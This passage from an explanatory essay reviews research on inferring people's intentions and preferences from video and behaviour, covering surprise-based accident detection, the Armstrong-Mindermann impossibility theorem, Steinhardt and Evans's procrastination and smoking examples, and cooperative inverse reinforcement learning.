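Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, measured surprise instead. A vision-language model writes several guesses about what will happen next, and the system gives each guess a probability before and after the next frame. The surprise is

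Σ P(after) × ln[P(after) / P(before)]

Suppose a system predicts that a skater will land a jump (probability 0.80), fall (0.15) or stop (0.05). If the next frame changes these probabilities to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the surprise is about 1.27. If it changes them to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the surprise is only 0.01. The system marks the moment when surprise peaks as the moment when things went wrong.

| System | Classify a clip | Find the moment within 1 second | Within 0.25 seconds | Predict 1.5 seconds ahead |
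|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Amount of movement only | 44.0% | 50.7% | 23.1% | – |
| Playback-speed training (2019) | 61.6% | 65.3% | 36.6% | 56.7% |
| Labelled-action training (2019) | 64.0% | 75.9% | 46.7% | 59.7% |
| Duka and colleagues | 76.9% | 72.8% | 42.8% | 78.1% |
| Ravi and colleagues | – | 69.1% | 62.9% | – |
| People | – | 88.0% | 62.1% | – |

SPIKE-RL matches people at the stricter threshold, though Ravi and colleagues used a smaller set of test videos than the original study. At the looser threshold, it is 19 points behind. About 31% of its answers are off by more than a second, compared with 12% for people. When people miss the marked moment, their answers are usually close to it, but when SPIKE-RL misses, it has probably picked out a different event.

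Surprise also differs from a lack of intention. A skater who jumps into a pond on purpose will surprise most viewers. If someone burns the toast by accident every morning, people who know them will expect it. The method works on these videos because each was chosen for showing a mishap.

The labels also may not match what the people in the videos intended, because workers judged how an action looked and nobody asked the people themselves. Epstein and colleagues cite evidence that playback speed affects how deliberate an action seems to a human viewer. The scheme also treats what follows the marked moment as accidental, which would include a falling skater's deliberate grab for a rail.

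The hardest cases for the original networks included slipping on ice, being unable to see an obstacle, and not knowing something relevant, such as that fire is hot. In several of these cases, the movement may look normal until the accident, and it is a mistake because of something the person didn't know.

Models have also had trouble explaining accidents. *Black Swan* (2024) uses 1,655 of the same videos. In one test, a model sees the beginning and end of a video and chooses the best of three accounts of the hidden middle. GPT-4o scored 65.1% and people 90.0%. In another, the model watches the whole video and judges whether an earlier guess about it was right. GPT-4o scored 60.1% on these yes-or-no questions and people 92.0%. Newer models would presumably do better. The second result still matters for learning preferences, because an observer who can't give up a first guess will keep treating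 an accident as a choice.

*Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) reports that models asked why an action had gone wrong often invented reasons. *EgoOops* (2024) found that models had limited ability to recognise corrections in first-person recordings of people following written instructions. Yet corrections are among the best clues to intention. If someone pours water into the wrong jug and immediately tips it out, the second action shows that the first was a mistake.

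Accidents can be useful training material. Epstein and Vondrick argued in *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) that a model can't learn to separate goals from actions if it is trained only on videos of people succeeding, because the two then always coincide. They trained their model on both successes and failures, and it often predicted goals as well as, or better than, models trained on large labelled collections of successful actions.

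Most of these accidents look different from deliberate acts, at least once they are under way. In 2005, the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod described a case where the movements are identical. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who operates on patients to cure them. Mr Hyde, the same man, makes the same cuts because he enjoys his victims' pain. Someone who watched only the hand and the scalpel could not tell which of the two was operating. Jacob and Jeannerod used the case to criticise the idea that we understand other people's intentions by internally simulating their movements.

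Video that showed more than the hand would distinguish Jekyll's intention from Hyde's, because Jekyll's patients are under anaesthetic and Hyde's victims are not. Context often reveals intentions in kitchens too, but only where different intentions usually come with different surroundings. Someone making tea for a guest out of affection may be in exactly the same kitchen as someone doing it out of duty.

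### Beliefs and plans outside the frame

Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it closed. A model that assumes they knew the opening hours has to explain the trip some other way, and may infer that they like walking. This is the same error as with the empty cupboard in the discussion of EgoToM, but its consequences last longer when the model is learning preferences. The next time the person wants coffee, the model may recommend a walk.

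Steinhardt and Evans add cases in which the right inference is less clear. A person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, they may have picked up the wrong packet, or they may want one of its side effects. Another person keeps forgetting their passwords, and a model that observes their keystrokes might infer that they enjoy resetting passwords. Allowing for false beliefs would help in the drug case, but the password case also requires a theory of what people forget.

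Predictive accuracy can also be misleading when people follow long plans. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could be right every day, but small errors elsewhere could make it less accurate than the first.

When models are scored on the probabilities they give, a model that is wrong about what a person prefers can still score higher. Suppose the "enjoys boring work" model gives 0.99 to boring work every day, which leaves 0.01 for what happens on day 100. Multiplying the daily probabilities gives 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The model that correctly represents the plan gives 0.9 to the right event on day 100, but it allows for occasional days off, so it gives only 0.94 to boring work on each of the other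 days. Its score is 0.94⁹⁹ × 0.9, or about 0.0020, which is lower than the wrong model's. With 0.95 instead of 0.94, the right model would have scored higher.

A model that knows a person's goal should predict the details of their behaviour better, because someone working towards a goal will do even the boring work in a particular way. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but the gain in prediction may be too small for the correct theory of a person to be selected. They cite the precedent of language models, where those that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than those built around the trees linguists use to describe sentences.

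The wrong model eventually fails. If a shortcut to the goal appeared on day 50, the model would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the boring work. A researcher could look for such moments and give them extra weight. This is close to Steinhardt and Evans's proposal to concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

Finding those moments requires long recordings of the same person, and most video datasets consist of short recordings of many people. Ego4D has under four hours per camera wearer on average. Steinhardt and Evans compare such datasets to opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate and 4% away. Similarly, if half of the people in a dataset drink tea on a given morning, half of them may always drink tea,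 or all of them may drink it every other day.

### Alice puts off her paper

Even complete information about a person's situation and plans isn't enough to infer their preferences if the model is built on the wrong theory of how they make decisions. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and finishing brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she waits. Alice writes the paper on the ninth day, whereas a perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never.

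The first observer in the simulation makes the usual assumption that Alice is rational apart from random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally writes it, the observer attributes her whole pattern of behaviour to randomness, and after nine days of observation its estimate of R is back roughly where it began.

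The second observer allows for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives too much weight to costs and benefits that are close at hand. In the standard formula, an outcome d days away has its value divided by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1 and R is 10, and the reward arrives three days after the deadline whenever she does the work. On day 1, the options look like this to her:

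- Write today: −1 + 10/12 = −0.17
- Write tomorrow: −1/2 + 10/12 = 0.33

Every day until the deadline, writing tomorrow looks better to Alice than writing today by half a unit. On day 9 she can no longer put it off, and writing is worth −1 + 10/4 = 1.5, so she writes the paper. Alice can therefore value the paper at ten times the effort and still leave it until the last day, so the second observer never becomes confident that she doesn't care about it.

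The most direct way to handle human irrationality is to build the bias into the model and estimate its strength along with the preferences. Assuming that people discount hyperbolically, for example, lets researchers infer more from existing data. But researchers have to think of the bias first, and a model with hyperbolic discounting can't explain forgotten passwords.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested how a wrong assumption about whether a person is still learning affects inferences about their preferences. Simulated people moved around a small grid with one hole and two rewards, and some were still learning how to get around. An observer had to work out which of 25 combinations of reward values applied, starting with a probability of 4% for each. When the observer mistook a learner for someone whose behaviour was fixed, the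 probability it gave to the true combination was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Mistaking someone whose behaviour was fixed for a learner was about as bad.

Getting the general kind of model right mattered more than getting its details right. In a further test, every observer knew that the person was learning, but some assumed the wrong value for a setting that controls how the outcome of an attempt changes the learner's view of earlier steps. When the true value was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the correct rewards a probability of at least 20%. This is encouraging because nobody will ever have an exact model of a real person. But the simulated people followed simple learning rules written by the researchers, and real cooks may depart from any such rule in ways that matter more.

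Giles and Chan also found that learners can reveal more about their preferences than experts do. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again has shown that they like apples. First attempts at a new recipe might be informative in the same way, provided the model treats them as first attempts.

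### Bob's cigarettes and unlimited data

In all of these examples, better data or a better model could in principle correct the error. Steinhardt and Evans give an example where observing more behaviour wouldn't help. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a completely effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the harm, or convinced that he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a huge range of real and imagined situations, but most people would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

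Bob's choice of cigarettes doesn't show whether he values smoking. Smokers who value it and smokers who don't could behave alike, and people draw on what they know about addiction to decide which kind he is. One could follow Samuelson and say that Bob prefers cigarettes by definition if he would choose them in every situation, but that definition doesn't settle whether the assistant should offer him one.

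Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose similar arguments Steinhardt and Evans cite, considers a case in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. All the practical problems with video would disappear, since there would be nothing left to record. We would still have to work out from the table what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem, and he thinks nobody knows how to solve it.

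Correct predictions of what a person does include their mistakes. If someone burns the onions whenever they cook, a perfect predictor will predict burnt onions. A useful assistant needs to know whether to turn down the heat, which depends on whether this person likes their onions black or gets distracted. The usual way to improve a machine learning model is to make its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here because the predictions are already perfect. The assistant needs a way to decide which parts of the behaviour are errors, and Christiano doubts that writing down a full model of human error would be any easier than writing down a full model of human behaviour.

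Christiano accepts that the approach can work in a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people behave sensibly enough for a simple model of random mistakes to be adequate. That model is unlikely to be enough for designing a city or running a company. Many of the tasks that the robots in the previous section learned, such as opening a microwave, are at the easy end of this range.

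### Two minus signs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, representing what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

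Suppose someone always makes tea when they could have coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the person | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How they choose | What they make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | The option with the highest value | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | The option with the lowest value | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the values are | Tea |

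The second row works for any behaviour, however complicated. For every planner p, define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A person who skilfully pursues R does the same things in every situation as a person who skilfully pursues the opposite of −R, because the two minus signs cancel. The third row shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner may ignore the reward function.

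The earlier tests with instant and fresh coffee therefore depend on the unstated assumption that the person is trying to get what they want. If someone takes fresh coffee as soon as it is free, we conclude that they like it and that the price had put them off. But an anti-rational person who hates fresh coffee would take it too. Changing the circumstances helps to distinguish between ordinary explanations, but it can't show that the assumption is true.

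When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Turning the rational account into the anti-rational one takes only the two minus signs, so the programs are almost the same length and simplicity gives no real reason to prefer either one.

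Worse, the simplest accounts may be absurd ones. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the indifferent account contains hardly anything else. A realistic account must also specify which parts of the behaviour are biases and how strong they are. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture with informal support, since nobody can write down the realistic account and measure its complexity. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

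If a machine has no information beyond a person's behaviour, any policy it follows could serve that person badly. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the person's true reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible regret under some possible reward function.

### What people assume about one another

One objection is that people infer each other's preferences every day and often agree about them. For example, people who see a colleague making tea assume that the colleague wants to make it, rather than that the colleague is trying to avoid tea and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that their theorem also applies to human observers. If people can infer preferences, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative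 assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour as well as what people are like. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

This reply shows that useful inference is possible, but not that there is a single correct set of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. The assumptions are likely to be firm where nearly everyone agrees, as with tea, and shaky in cases like Bob's.

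Vision-language models have probably learned many of these assumptions from human-written text, which would help explain why they do well on questions about immediate purposes. If so, the anti-rational account poses little danger in practice, because current models are unlikely to produce it. The more realistic risk is that a model applies the most common assumption to someone it doesn't fit, for example by inferring that a person who burns their onions must be careless.

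### What a room reveals

Some evidence about preferences is visible before anyone acts. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged their homes to suit themselves. If a robot finds a fragile vase intact, the owner has probably been taking care not to break it. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wants apples picked, since someone must have put them there.

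Their method considers everything the owner, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the present state of the room:

P(room | reward) = Σ P(past | reward), over all pasts that end in this room

The method then looks for the reward function that makes the observed state of the room most probable. Suppose Alice has walked past the vase 20 times, and someone who didn't care about it would have had a 10% chance of breaking it each time. If she didn't care, the vase would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If a careful person would never break it, and both kinds of person were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Alice cares is now 0.89. If she had passed it only once, the probability would be 0.53. Shah and Krasheninnikov found the same limit in their tests,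 where a vase far from Alice's usual path revealed little about her preferences.

This reply adds data, which for egocentric video need no extra collection because every kitchen recording already shows the kitchen. The data are particularly good at revealing what people want to keep as it is, which they may never mention or act on while a camera is running. But the method also assumes that Alice is rational apart from random mistakes, and it needs a model of how the world works to reconstruct the past. Shah and Krasheninnikov tested it only in small simulated grids, where the robot was given the effects of every action in advance.

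The method can also repeat the mistake about Alice and her paper. It won't infer a wish for tidiness from a messy room, although many people with messy rooms would love them to be tidy. In a shared kitchen, the arrangement of the shelves may reflect the wishes of whoever cares most about it.

### Machines that can ask

A machine that only watches people is limited to what they happen to reveal. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and to hold back when it is unsure. It also gives the person a reason to teach the machine, for example by putting the preferred mug next to the kettle where the machine will notice it.

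Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 60% chance that someone wants tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 1 to the person, the wrong one is worth −1, and being asked a question subtracts 0.1. Making tea without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is the better choice until the robot is more than 95% sure which drink the person wants.

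People's answers to questions are usually much more informative than another hour of video. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour. An anti-rational person who hated tea would say "tea, please". The machine still has to assume that people's answers generally reflect what they want, which is fairly safe for drinks but less safe when someone is embarrassed, wants to please, or has never thought about the question.

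Bob might say that he wants to stop smoking and then light a cigarette. Neither his words nor his behaviour would be enough on its own for a machine to infer what he prefers. Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of giving most weight to the choices people make after careful reflection, when they have taken advice or tried the alternatives. This adds the assumption that reflection brings people closer to what they really value. It also calls for different recordings, because people rarely deliberate over everyday actions such as filling a kettle. Footage of someone trying out two coffee machines for a week before buying one would be more useful than a year of recordings of their ordinary mornings.
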